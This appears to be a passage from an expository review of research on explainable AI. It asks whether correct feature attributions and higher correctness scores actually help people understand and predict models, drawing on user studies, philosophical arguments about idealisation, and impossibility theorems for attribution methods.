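Participants also described each architectural style in their own words, and a language model graded the descriptions. The average score was 54.6% after incorrect explanations, 60.0% after correct ones and 62.4% after answers alone. Only the difference between incorrect explanations and answers alone was significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.046). This is better evidence that a wrong explanation can leave people with wrong ideas, although the ideas were about architecture rather than the model's decisions.

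*Explanations considered harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2024) found the largest effect, though its experiment was the smallest. It gave 22 master's students 19 logic puzzles and a simulated chatbot that answered 13 of them correctly. Six of the correct answers came with a misleading explanation. For example, the chatbot correctly discarded the word "flowers" in one puzzle but explained that the remaining words were colours, when they were names of flowers.

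Students were less accurate when a correct answer came with a misleading reason. A randomly chosen score from the puzzles with good reasons would be higher than one from the puzzles with misleading reasons about 79% of the time (a common language effect size of 0.79). Confidence did not differ significantly, which Cabitza and colleagues take as a sign that the students hadn't noticed anything wrong. With 22 people, though, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

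The study paired the good and the misleading reasons with different puzzles, so the puzzles themselves could have contributed to the result. Cabitza and colleagues report that the puzzles with misleading reasons were easier, which would make the true effect larger than the measured one. They also found that the weakest quarter of students lost more accuracy than the strongest quarter, but they had used the same accuracy scores to form those groups. They describe the study as exploratory.

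Baer and colleagues point out that all three teams measured how accurately people worked with an AI, so changes in trust could explain the results. In the architecture experiment, someone who copied every answer would have scored 100% with the AI's help without knowing anything about how it worked, and might have done at least as well as someone who understood it well.

### Right about the model or right about the task

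In these experiments, the researchers judged whether an explanation was right about the task, whereas correctness scores measure whether it is right about the model. Morrison and colleagues checked descriptions against a bird guide, and Spitzer and colleagues checked explanations against facts about architecture. The chatbot in the puzzle experiment was a mock-up, so there was no model for its reasons to describe.

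A model may rely on a spurious cue, like the timestamp on the cancer images, which correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) recounts an example from the developers of LIME, in which a model could reliably tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. LIME showed that the model was using the snow in the background, because the wolves in its training photographs tended to be standing in snow.

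Suppose one person reads an explanation that highlights the snow, another reads one that highlights the animal's muzzle, and both then see a husky in the snow. The first person will correctly predict that the model answers "wolf". The second will predict "husky" and be wrong about the model's answer, even though the animal is a husky.

By the standards of the architecture experiment, the explanation about snow would count as incorrect. Morrison and colleagues found their similar photographs by comparing features that a computer vision system had extracted from the images, so a mixed set of species may have accurately shown which images the system treated as similar, even though they labelled it incorrect. In one case, the AI mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler, and all three photographs showed Tennessee warblers. They also labelled this explanation incorrect, but it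 showed the correct species and gave people a reason to doubt the AI.

The three experiments are good evidence that false statements about a task can lead people to worse decisions, even when the accompanying advice is correct. The experiments are only indirect evidence that people need a correct explanation to understand a model.

### A recommender explained truthfully and untruthfully

An older and much smaller experiment did ask people how a system worked. For *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues built a music recommender and varied the soundness and completeness of its explanations. Soundness is how truthful each part of an explanation is, and completeness is how much of the system the explanation covers. An explanation can be high in one and low in the other.

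The recommender first chose artists by finding 15 listeners with tastes similar to the user's and seeing which other artists they played. It then chose songs using 100 decision trees, which are flowcharts of questions about features such as loudness and tempo. Each tree predicted whether the user would like a song, and the system combined the predictions.

Kulesza and colleagues varied soundness only in the explanation of the song step. The most truthful version showed four of the 100 trees. A less truthful version showed a single tree trained to imitate all 100. The least truthful version showed a tree that used only one feature, such as loudness. They varied completeness by changing how many of the 15 listeners they showed and by including or leaving out the system's certainty and a chart of the whole process.

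Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs and said why they thought the system had chosen each one. Their scores, from 0 to 10, were based on the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones. Three of the four highest scores came from people given explanations that were highly sound and complete. People given complete but unsound explanations had the second-highest average. Those given sound but incomplete explanations scored among the lowest, and most of those given explanations with medium soundness and completeness also scored low.

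Kulesza and colleagues conclude that completeness matters more than soundness, but each group had only four or five people, so this conclusion is tentative and needs follow-up. Still, people with the least truthful explanations came second, which seems to count against the idea that an explanation must be correct.

People given unsound explanations did not learn the part that the explanations distorted. In the final questionnaire, only people whose explanations were both highly sound and highly complete correctly described how the system chose songs. The group with unsound explanations did best on how the system chose artists, a step their explanations described truthfully. This suggests that an explanation can be false in one part and still teach people about the others.

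Truthful detail also had drawbacks. People who saw several decision trees for each song kept going back to them and looked at the chart of the whole process about half as often as people who saw the one-feature tree. They also expressed uncertainty or asked for more information more than twice as often as the others. This may be why a truthful explanation of the song step helped so little when people lacked information about the rest of the process.

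### Simplification as in science

Many explanation methods use a simpler model to stand in for the original, as the single decision tree did for the 100 trees. To explain a rejected loan application, for example, LIME runs the lender's model on many copies of the application with altered salaries, debts and credit scores, then fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The applicant sees the weights of that sum, even though the lender's model may be a neural network that doesn't use a simple weighted sum to make its decisions.

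Some critics reject on principle any method that explains a model by using a simpler one. Fleisher calls their argument the rationalisation objection and reconstructs it in three premises: the simple model computes a different function from the original, it matches the original's outputs imperfectly, and anything with both faults probably provides no significant understanding. The critics conclude that explanations of this kind provide none.

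Fleisher accepts the first two premises and denies the third. Scientists often learn from idealisations, which are features of a scientific model that misrepresent what it describes. Students who learn Newton's mechanics gain real understanding of why objects fall, although the theory is strictly false and general relativity is more accurate. Understanding comes in degrees, and a simplified account can provide some of it.

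The argument depends on Fleisher's view that an explanation has to supply information about causal patterns, which are regular ways in which changing one thing changes another. On this view, a person understands why something happened if they accept that information and can use it. Suppose the loan applicant is told that income counted most. If a higher income would have changed the decision for applicants like this one, the applicant has learned something true about the network, even though the weighted sum is a false description of its calculations.

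Fleisher still requires explanations to be highly faithful, since a simple model that often disagrees with the original would not represent it at all. But frequent agreement isn't enough, because some simplifications do harm by being wrong in a particular place.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks how to tell a successful idealisation from a deceptive explanation. One example is a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. This put too much of the blame on farms and so distorted the comparison people wanted to make between farms and roads. The modellers later removed the simplification. The ideal gas law also contains falsehoods, such as treating molecules as points that don't attract one another, but physicists keep it because these falsehoods do little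 harm to the calculations they use it for.

The comparison with science also overlooks that scientists know more about their simplifications than most users of explanations do. A physicist knows what the ideal gas law ignores and roughly when it will fail, but someone who sees a heatmap or a list of weights usually doesn't know what the method simplified and may take the explanation for a literal account of the model. Fleisher quotes critics, Babic and colleagues, who call the result "ersatz understanding", meaning that people wrongly believe they understand the model better.

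The music experiment gives this reply some support. The three people who trusted their explanations least had all received complete but unsound ones, so some people in that group sensed a problem. One was puzzled that loudness kept appearing in the explanations and energy never did. But the group could not tell what the problem was. When Kulesza and colleagues asked separately whether the explanations were accurate and whether they included everything important, this group rated them slightly more accurate than complete, when the reverse was true.

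Still, the reply doesn't show that users must know what an explanation simplifies to gain any understanding from it. A user who doesn't know that an explanation is simplified can predict the model correctly wherever the simplification holds, and so has the ability that forward simulation tests. But that user has no warning of where the simplification stops holding, and so can't safely use the explanation on new cases.

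### How much correctness is necessary

The hiring model from earlier gives 3 points for a degree, 2 for experience and 1 for a reference, and recommends an interview at 4 points or more. Suppose one applicant hears that the company interviews anyone with a degree, and another hears that it interviews anyone with at least two of the three items. Both simplifications are false, but each matches the model on seven of the eight possible combinations. The first is wrong about applicants with only a degree, and the second is wrong about applicants with experience and a reference but no degree.

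| Question | Model | "Anyone with a degree" | "Anyone with two items" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone without a degree get an interview? | No | No | Yes |
| Is a degree enough without anything else? | No | Yes | No |

The first rule would help someone deciding whether to study for a degree, but the second would be more useful to someone who already has a degree and wonders whether to look for work experience before applying. The rules are equally accurate overall, but each is wrong about something the other gets right.

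People can understand a model's decisions even when the explanations are not fully correct. Either applicant could predict seven of the model's eight possible decisions from a false rule. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, eight people could both state and apply the classifier's rule when the explanations were 85% correct.

A weaker claim is that an explanation must be correct enough. The near-total failure at 70% and 55% makes this plausible, but there is no reason to expect the same cut-off in other settings. That experiment had only one short feature to find, so any shift of the heatmap moved it off that feature. If an explanation covers many features, an error of the same size might affect one the user doesn't need to know about.

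The evidence best fits the view that an explanation must be correct about the parts that matter for the user's question. This view explains why the misplaced heatmaps failed and why the music listeners understood only the step that their explanation described truthfully. It also explains why the Dutch simplification was unacceptable even though larger falsehoods in physics are acceptable. The support is indirect, because none of these experiments kept the total amount of error constant while moving it from a part that mattered to one that didn't.

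Even this version applies only to what people learn from the explanation, not to what they learn from watching the model's inputs and outputs. For someone who depends on the explanation, where an error occurs can matter as much as how large it is. An overall correctness score doesn't show where the error is, so both hiring rules would score seven out of eight.

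## Whether explanation methods with higher scores teach users more

Developers choosing an explanation method usually have an overall correctness score for each one, and hope that users will learn most from the method with the highest score. Several teams have tested this by comparing how real methods rank on computed scores with how they rank on people's performance when using the explanations. The two rankings rarely match, which is a good reason not to choose a method for teaching users by its score alone. The mismatch is much weaker evidence that correctness doesn't matter, because real methods also differ in many other ways.

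### Six methods on three image tasks

In the main benchmark, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people online and analysed data from the 723 who passed their screening. Each participant tried to learn how one model sorted pictures into two classes. One model labelled huskies and wolves by the background, as in the LIME developers' example. Another separated the leaves of two plant families that non-experts can't tell apart by shape. The third labelled kit foxes and red foxes, which it often confuses. It was a standard network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

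In each of three short sessions, participants studied five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Most participants saw a heatmap for each of the first five images. Nobody saw heatmaps during the test, because a heatmap might reveal the answer to someone who had learned nothing about the model. In the husky and fox tasks, the model was wrong about half of the images, so a participant who just named the animal in each image would score about 50%.

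Colin and colleagues tested six attribution methods, with about 30 people per method in each task. Grad-CAM highlights broad regions, using the coarse grid of features near the end of an image network. Occlusion covers the image one patch at a time and records how the output changes. The other four start from the gradient at each pixel. Saliency shows the gradient directly, while SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input average it or combine it with the pixel's value. Another group saw no heatmaps, and a control group saw maps of whatever stood out visually, regardless of the model.

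The measure of success, called utility, is a ratio:

utility = prediction accuracy after training with heatmaps ÷ prediction accuracy after training without them

A utility of 1 means the heatmaps made no difference. On the husky task, people without heatmaps averaged 61.6% over the three sessions and people with Grad-CAM averaged 82.5%, which gives a utility of 82.5/61.6, or 1.34.

| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
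|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control (ignores the model) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no heatmap on the husky task, as were Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on the leaf task. No method helped on the fox task. Saliency tied for last among the real methods on the husky task but tied for first on the leaf task. Colin and colleagues suggest that its rank depends on the size of the feature the model uses. The husky model used large stretches of background, which Saliency breaks up into specks. The leaf model used veins and edges, which Grad-CAM is too coarse to pick out.

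The utility ratios aren't comparable across tasks. People with Grad-CAM averaged between 82% and 83% on both the husky and leaf tasks, but the utility was 1.34 on the husky task and only 1.10 on the leaf task, because people without heatmaps already averaged 75% on the leaves.

The control maps offer a little evidence on whether a wrong heatmap is worse than none, which Baer and colleagues could not test. Colin and colleagues take the utility of 0.95 on the husky task as a sign that a wrong explanation does harm, but the difference is only three percentage points between groups of about 30 people. On the leaves task, the control group did slightly better than the group without heatmaps. The control group is more useful for ruling out that any heatmap helps simply by making people look harder.

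### Deletion scores compared with learning

Colin and colleagues then computed a deletion score for each method on each task and plotted it against utility. If more correct heatmaps teach people more, methods with better deletion scores should have had higher utility. On the two tasks where heatmaps helped, the relation was weak and possibly negative, and some of the least useful methods had some of the best scores. Two other correctness scores, including the insertion score, did not predict utility any better. Poor deletion scores also could not explain why heatmaps failed to help on the fox task.

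Colin and colleagues also suggest that focusing too much on correctness may make explanations less useful. Their data can't establish this, because they compared six existing methods and never altered one to raise its score, so they couldn't observe how that would affect learning.

The study also looked for better predictors of usefulness. On the husky task, simpler heatmaps (those with smaller compressed image files) tended to be more useful, but the result on the leaves task was inconclusive. A more promising measure was how alike the two classes looked in the highlighted places. Software that approximates human judgements of similarity compared the patches a method highlighted in one class with those it highlighted in the other. On the husky task, similarity was lowest for Grad-CAM, at 0.24, and highest for the two least useful methods, at about 0.31. The published values for the six methods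 on that task give a correlation of about −0.97 between similarity and utility.

Every method had a similarity of at least 0.378 on the foxes. Colin and colleagues propose that heatmaps, however correct, stop helping once the highlighted regions look too much alike, because people can see where to look but not what matters there. However, Integrated Gradients helped people significantly on the leaf task with a similarity of 0.411, as high as any method had on the foxes, which is evidence against any fixed cut-off. The study used only one pair of foxes, so something else about that pair may also have made the task hard.

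### Other tests and other scores

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared ratings, tests and computed scores in one study. Their 166 participants were graduates in information or communication technology, and each saw heatmaps from only one method, either Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation. Guided Backpropagation is a gradient method whose heatmaps look like outline drawings. In each of 12 rounds, participants studied three images of one class with their heatmaps. They then estimated how often the classifier was right about that class and predicted which of six further images it would classify correctly. Kares and colleagues had predicted in their preregistration that Guided Backpropagation would do best.

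| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average error in estimating the classifier's accuracy, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Share of predictions that were wrong | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |

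Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The Grad-CAM group did best on the tests, although its lead over the Guided Backpropagation group in the share of wrong predictions was not significant. Guided Backpropagation had the best value on four of the seven computed scores, including deletion. The best method therefore depended on the kind of evaluation. None of the methods worked very well, since even the Grad-CAM group got 37% of its predictions wrong, compared with about half for random answers.

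Grad-CAM also had an advantage unrelated to correctness. Its heatmaps lay over the original photograph, whereas LIME's showed the photograph only faintly and Guided Backpropagation's left it out. But the original photograph appeared directly above every heatmap, which may have reduced this advantage.

Kares and colleagues also asked whether, within each group, people made better estimates in rounds whose heatmaps had better scores. For deletion scores, they did in two of the three groups. For insertion scores, people in the LIME group made worse estimates when the score was better. These results rest on only 12 classes, and the analysis accounted for differences between participants but not between classes. If people tend to guess 75% whatever they see, their estimates will be accurate for a class on which the classifier is right 75% of the time, even if the heatmaps didn't help them.

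The choice of score can reverse a ranking of explanation methods. In *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods* (Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2021), about 3,200 online workers named the food or animal in photographs that appeared bit by bit, starting with the pixels a method ranked highest. Workers needed the fewest pixels with Grad-CAM and the most with a random ordering. Scoring the methods by running the model on only the top-ranked pixels gave nearly the same ranking. But on the food photographs, the deletion score put Grad-CAM last, behind the random ordering.

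Lu and colleagues suspect that deleting many scattered pixels acts like adding noise, which can fool a network even when the object is still visible. If they are right, fine, speckled heatmaps score better on deletion than the solid regions that people often find easier to use. That would help to explain why Guided Backpropagation did so well on deletion in the study by Kares and colleagues, and why deletion scores did not match utility in the study by Colin and colleagues. The close match between the workers and the other score is less impressive than it sounds, because both the people and the network only had to recognise an object from a few pixels, not work out how a model decides.

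Some other scores compare heatmaps with boxes that people have drawn around the object. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) had 320 lay people judge whether a classifier's labels were right, and correlated their accuracy on each image with three such scores. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet photographs, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for the other combinations of method and image collection.

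This is weak evidence about correctness, because a box around the object isn't a ground-truth explanation. A correct heatmap of the husky model would highlight the snow, which is outside the box. The accuracy measure was also rough, because on average only about two people judged each image with a given heatmap. An image's accuracy was therefore often 0%, 50% or 100%, and random error of that size pulls any correlation towards zero.

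### Clarity, confidence and quality ratings

Two studies from 2026 compared computed scores with people's ratings of explanations. One of them, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), examined Shapley values, the attributions that SHAP produces. These values depend on the baseline, and the study compared eight ways of choosing it. Its 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 reviews of cases about credit, income, health and fraud. For each case, they saw the model's risk score and usually a bar chart of the four most important features. They decided whether the case was risky, then rated their confidence and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

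No variant significantly improved the reviewers' decisions, though the estimates were imprecise. For the variant with the best result, the odds of a correct decision were 1.19 times those without an explanation, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.8 to 1.7. Confidence did rise, and with one variant the odds of a stronger confidence rating were 1.58 times those without an explanation. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that explanations with this effect may encourage people to rely too much on a model.

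The computed scores did not predict which variants people found clear. The variant with an all-zeros baseline had the best deletion score and the worst clarity ratings, and the one with the best insertion score was also among the most confusing. Every variant appeared in the same kind of bar chart, so differences in format can't explain the mismatch. But the chart showed only four features, even when the model used 54, while the deletion and insertion scores covered all of them. The people rating the variants therefore couldn't see some of the differences that affected the scores.

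The other study concerns counterfactual explanations, which show a changed version of the input that would get a different output. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked 167 people to rate 85 such explanations, about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, for qualities such as plausibility and sufficient detail. The researchers compared the ratings with seven metrics, including how many features the explanation changed and how close the changed case was to the training data.

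Across all 85 explanations, only one metric correlated significantly with the combined rating, at 0.31. Several correlations that were negative in the mushroom dataset were positive in the obesity dataset. Combining metrics did not help much either. For every type of statistical model with a reported average, the typical combination predicted ratings worse than using the mean rating would have. Within each dataset, the study had enough explanations to detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more.

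However, Liedeker and colleagues' results provide little evidence about correctness. A correct counterfactual explanation must at least describe a change that alters the model's output, and the explanations had already passed that check. The metrics mostly measured other qualities, such as how small or realistic the change was.

Ratings of clarity, confidence and quality don't measure understanding, and neither study tested whether people could predict the model's output or state its decision rule. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, many people who could not predict the classifier's output still said they understood it. A score might therefore predict understanding even if it fails to predict ratings, or it might predict ratings well only because it reflects what people find appealing.

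### What a weak correlation can show

The studies that did test people's predictions are limited by how few methods they compared. With six methods, a correlation has to be stronger than 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Suppose that correctness and learning correlate at 0.8 across methods because correctness strongly affects learning, and that the deletion score correlates with true correctness at 0.61, as Zhang and colleagues found in their easier setting. If the errors in the score are unrelated to learning, the score and learning should correlate at about 0.61 × 0.8, or 0.49. A study of six methods would usually miss this correlation, even though correctness strongly affects learning in this example.

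The methods may also be too similar in correctness for any difference in people's accuracy to show. If accuracy with two real methods differs as much as it did between Baer and colleagues' 100% and 85% groups, a comparison with 30 people per method would find a significant difference only about a quarter of the time. Researchers tend to test well-known methods that work reasonably well, which leaves out the very poor explanations that would make an effect of correctness easiest to see.

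The remaining problem is that methods differ in several ways at once, which more participants would not solve. Grad-CAM and Saliency differ in how accurately they reflect the model, and also in how solid their highlights are, how much of the picture they cover and how easily people can relate them to the photograph. This causes confounding, in which another difference between the methods affects learning and hides or distorts the effect of correctness.

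An example with four imaginary methods shows how much confounding can mislead. Suppose that people start at 50% accuracy and gain 2 percentage points for every 0.1 increase in an explanation's correctness and 3 for every 0.1 increase in its compactness, which is how close the highlight comes to forming one solid region.

| Method | Correctness | Compactness | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
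| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 89% |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 85% |
| C | 0.8 | 0.5 | 81% |
| D | 0.9 | 0.3 | 77% |

People predict least accurately with the most correct method, and the correlation between correctness and accuracy is −1. Yet making any of these heatmaps more correct without changing its compactness would improve people's predictions. Differences in compactness could also produce a negative correlation among real methods.

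Baer and colleagues avoided this confound by keeping the intensity and texture of their heatmaps the same at every level of correctness. Comparisons of real methods answer the more practical question of which method to choose. Users get the whole method, including its speckles or solid regions, so someone choosing between Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation doesn't need to know whether the better one is better because of its correctness or its appearance. The evidence that scores are a poor guide to that choice therefore holds even if the comparisons are confounded.

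### What the scores can still do

Tests with people can fail to detect that an explanation has nothing to do with the model. Nguyen and colleagues tested a heatmap from software that finds the most prominent object in a picture without using the classifier. On ImageNet photographs, people who saw this heatmap correctly judged whether the classifier's label was right 72.1% of the time, compared with 72.6% for those who saw Grad-CAM and 72.4% for those who saw no heatmap.

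Researchers can catch such cases with a computed check, for example by replacing a network's learned weights with random ones and seeing whether the heatmap changes. If it hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned. Nguyen and colleagues mention that Grad-CAM passed this check, while Lu and colleagues cite research in which heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation barely changed. A person would struggle to notice the problem, because a neat outline of a dog looks sensible whether or not it depends on the learned weights.

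Some scores are better than others at detecting irrelevant explanations. Guided Backpropagation had the best deletion score in the comparison by Kares and colleagues, and Stassin and colleagues found that deletion could give random noise a good rank. In the study by Lu and colleagues, three of the four computed scores, all but deletion, ranked the random ordering last on both sets of photographs, as the workers did. A developer who wants to weed out irrelevant explanations therefore needs more than one check.

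It is also easier to identify bad explanations than to rank decent ones. A score can be accurate enough to separate a real attribution from noise but too crude to show which of two reasonable methods is more correct. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recommend using such scores for debugging, not as substitutes for studies with people.

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that existing scores mostly test explanations of why a model gave one answer and neglect why it gave that answer rather than another. They propose four new scores to fill such gaps. Someone trying to learn when a model answers "kit fox" rather than "red fox" needs the comparison, so a score that tests it might track learning more closely, but only an experiment with people could confirm that. Colin and colleagues put the cost of such an experiment at about $50 for testing one method on one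 of their tasks.

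## What users must still work out from a correct attribution

A feature attribution describes one decision, while a decision rule covers every input the model could receive. To predict a model, users must work out the rule from the attributions they see, and even a correct attribution may not contain enough information to do so. This may be one reason more than half of the people who saw fully correct heatmaps in the experiment by Baer and colleagues never learned to predict the classifier well.

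### Two rules with the same attribution

Suppose a lender scores applicants on the credit they already have, in units of $10,000 (*a*), and the number of payments they have missed (*b*). It accepts anyone with a score above 0. One possible rule is

f = 3a − 2b

under which more credit always raises the score. Another is

h = 3a(2 − a) − 2b

under which credit raises the score up to $10,000 and lowers it after that, perhaps because the lender thinks people with a lot of credit are overstretched.

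Under either rule, an applicant with $10,000 of credit and one missed payment scores 1 and gets the loan. The baseline applicant, who has no credit and no missed payments, scores 0. Compared with that baseline, the credit contributed +3 and the missed payment −2 under both rules.

A different attribution method would not help. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) consider methods whose attributions add up to the model's output minus its baseline output, and which give 0 to any feature that never affects the output. They prove that if a function depends on only one feature, such a method must give that feature the function's output minus its baseline output. Each of the lender's rules is the sum of a part that depends only on credit and a part that depends only on missed payments. If the method's attributions for a sum of functions are also the sum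 of its attributions for each function, it must therefore return +3 and −2 for both rules.

The rules disagree about an applicant with $20,000 of credit:

| Applicant | Result under *f* | Attributions under *f* | Result under *h* | Attributions under *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 of credit, one missed payment | 1, accept | +3 and −2 | 1, accept | +3 and −2 |
| $20,000 of credit, one missed payment | 4, accept | +6 and −2 | −2, reject | 0 and −2 |

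Someone who has seen only the attribution for the applicant with $10,000 can't tell whether the lender will accept the applicant with $20,000. Correcting the attribution would not help, because it contains no error.

An explanation's scope is the set of questions it contains enough information to answer. The attribution of +3 and −2 shows how far each item moved this applicant's score from the baseline, but whether more credit would help is outside its scope. A heatmap's scope is often narrower still, because it may show only where to look. Users must then work out what matters there, which is harder when the highlighted regions look alike, as they did in the fox task of Colin and colleagues.

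### What more examples add

The attribution for the applicant with $20,000 separates the two rules, since credit gets +6 under *f* and 0 under *h*. But a user who sees +6 can't be sure that the rule is *f*. The rule 3a − 2a(a − 1)(a − 2) − 2b gives the same scores as *f* when credit is zero, $10,000 or $20,000, because its middle term is zero at those values. For an applicant with $30,000 and one missed payment, *f* gives 7 and the other rule gives −5.

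More than one rule will fit any number of examples, so the user must also assume something about the kind of rule the model uses. A user who knows that the score is a weighted sum can read both weights off a single attribution (3 for each $10,000 of credit and −2 for each missed payment), but one who knows nothing about the form of the rule may need many examples.

The choice of examples also affects what a user can learn. Every applicant with exactly $10,000 of credit gets the same score and attributions from *f* and *h*, so a user could study a hundred of them without learning which rule the lender uses. To learn the rule, the user has to compare cases that differ, form a hypothesis, and test it on a case where a rival hypothesis gives a different prediction.

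### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the lender's two rules are an instance of a general problem. Its theorems apply to attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus the model's average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

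In their framework, a user sees the attribution for one input and wants to know how the model would behave if one feature moved within some range around its current value. For instance, the user may ask whether slightly more credit would raise the score. The theorems rest on two assumptions:

- The feature can take values throughout that range and beyond it, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range.
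- The model comes from a class flexible enough to follow any behaviour of interest inside the range and an unrelated, piecewise straight course outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size generally meet this condition.

The proof works by varying the model's output at the baseline. When a feature affects the output independently of other features, its attribution is the output at the feature's current value minus the output at the baseline. A flexible model can have a higher or lower output at the baseline without behaving differently near the current value, so the attribution can take any value. By the same reasoning, two models can respond to the feature in opposite ways near the current value, and the feature can still have the same attribution in both.

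So no way of reading the attribution can reliably tell such models apart. Suppose a user must say whether the score rises or falls with credit. The user has a lowest chance of being correct across the rising models, and another across the falling models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that these two chances add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin already reaches that limit, with a chance of 0.5 for each group, as does always answering "rises", with chances of 1 and 0.

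A positive attribution therefore doesn't always mean that increasing the feature would increase the output. Under the rule *h*, credit contributed +3 for the applicant with $10,000, but any more credit would lower that person's score. A feature can also make a difference when its attribution is zero. Credit gets 0 for the applicant with $20,000, who would be accepted with $10,000.

These results describe the worst case, so attributions might still work well for the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. They used attributions to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. With SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the judgements were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME, SmoothGrad and plain gradients,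 which examine only the model's behaviour near the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, all the methods were comparable to guessing, but each judgement concerned a single pixel, which few users would ask about.

### What the theorems leave open

If the model is a weighted sum, all of these methods recover its behaviour exactly. The theorems also don't cover features with only two or three possible values, such as the yes-or-no items in the hiring example.

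Many models are more flexible than a weighted sum but less flexible than the theorems assume. For smooth models, Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that any complete and linear method that ignores irrelevant features returns the gradient multiplied by the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder bounded by how sharply the model curves. For the applicant with $10,000 of credit, the gradient for credit under *f* is 3, so the attribution of +3 contains no remainder. Under *h* the gradient is 0, because the score is at its peak, so the whole +3 is remainder. An attribution is a better guide to the effect of small changes when the model is nearly straight, but users can't tell from the attribution whether the model is nearly straight.

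Gradients would distinguish *f* from *h* here. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients are reliable for small enough changes, but they can't be relied on for larger ones. The applicant can't learn from a gradient of 0 that another $10,000 of credit would lower the score by 3.

The most dependable alternative is to run the model again. One run on an applicant with $20,000 of credit would have answered the user's question about the lender. Harder questions need many more runs. In an example from Bilodeau and colleagues, a program checks whether a model responds to small changes in any of ten pixels where a watermark appears. If the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of the models that do respond, with no false alarms. A computer can easily do this if the user has access to the model.

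The theorems also concern a single attribution, and a collection of explanations can reveal far more. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) gives an algorithm that provably learns an entire two-layer network from its gradients at inputs the algorithm chooses. The number of gradients it needs doesn't grow with the number of input features. Gradients can therefore contain enough information to reconstruct such a network, but extracting it takes carefully chosen inputs and exact calculation, while a user typically looks at a few cases that someone else has picked.

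### Generalising from a few cases

*ExSum* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) examines how unreliable it can be to infer a model's general behavior from individual attributions. The model in the study classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In one positive sentence, SHAP gave the word "memorable" the highest score, 0.48, and the word "for" a score of −0.02. A reader might conclude that the model gives high scores to very positive words and ignores stop words (common words such as "the" and "of").

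Neither conclusion held up. Among words more positive than "memorable", only 3.1% scored 0.48 or higher. Covering 90% of them required a range from −0.01 to 1, which rules out little except negative scores. Stop words scored within 0.05 of zero only 64% of the time.

The researchers then used fixed procedures to imitate a reader who inspects 1, 10 or 30 sentences and draws rules from them. With 10 sentences, only one resulting rule held more than 80% of the time. Procedures that started from a belief about how the model ought to work did badly. Making a separate rule for every word worked best, but after 30 sentences it produced more than 500 rules, too many for anyone to understand. The researchers themselves spent about three hours writing nine rules using 300 sentences. Those rules held for 89% of words in new sentences, but they were so loose that randomly drawn scores would have satisfied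 them about 75% of the time.

The study had no outside participants, and its rules predict SHAP scores rather than the model's answers. Someone could misjudge the scores of individual words and still correctly predict that the model will call a glowing review positive. The results are better evidence that a few attributions can mislead people than that people can't learn to predict the model.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) point out in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* that a saliency map explains only one picture, so people must examine pictures one by one to reach a conclusion about a whole class. In an early test of whether people can do this, they trained networks on captioned photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, then removed the captions to see which networks had relied on them. Fifty online workers looked at saliency maps for four photographs at a time and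 rated how important the picture and the caption were to the model. Their ratings correctly identified which was more important 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The workers were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

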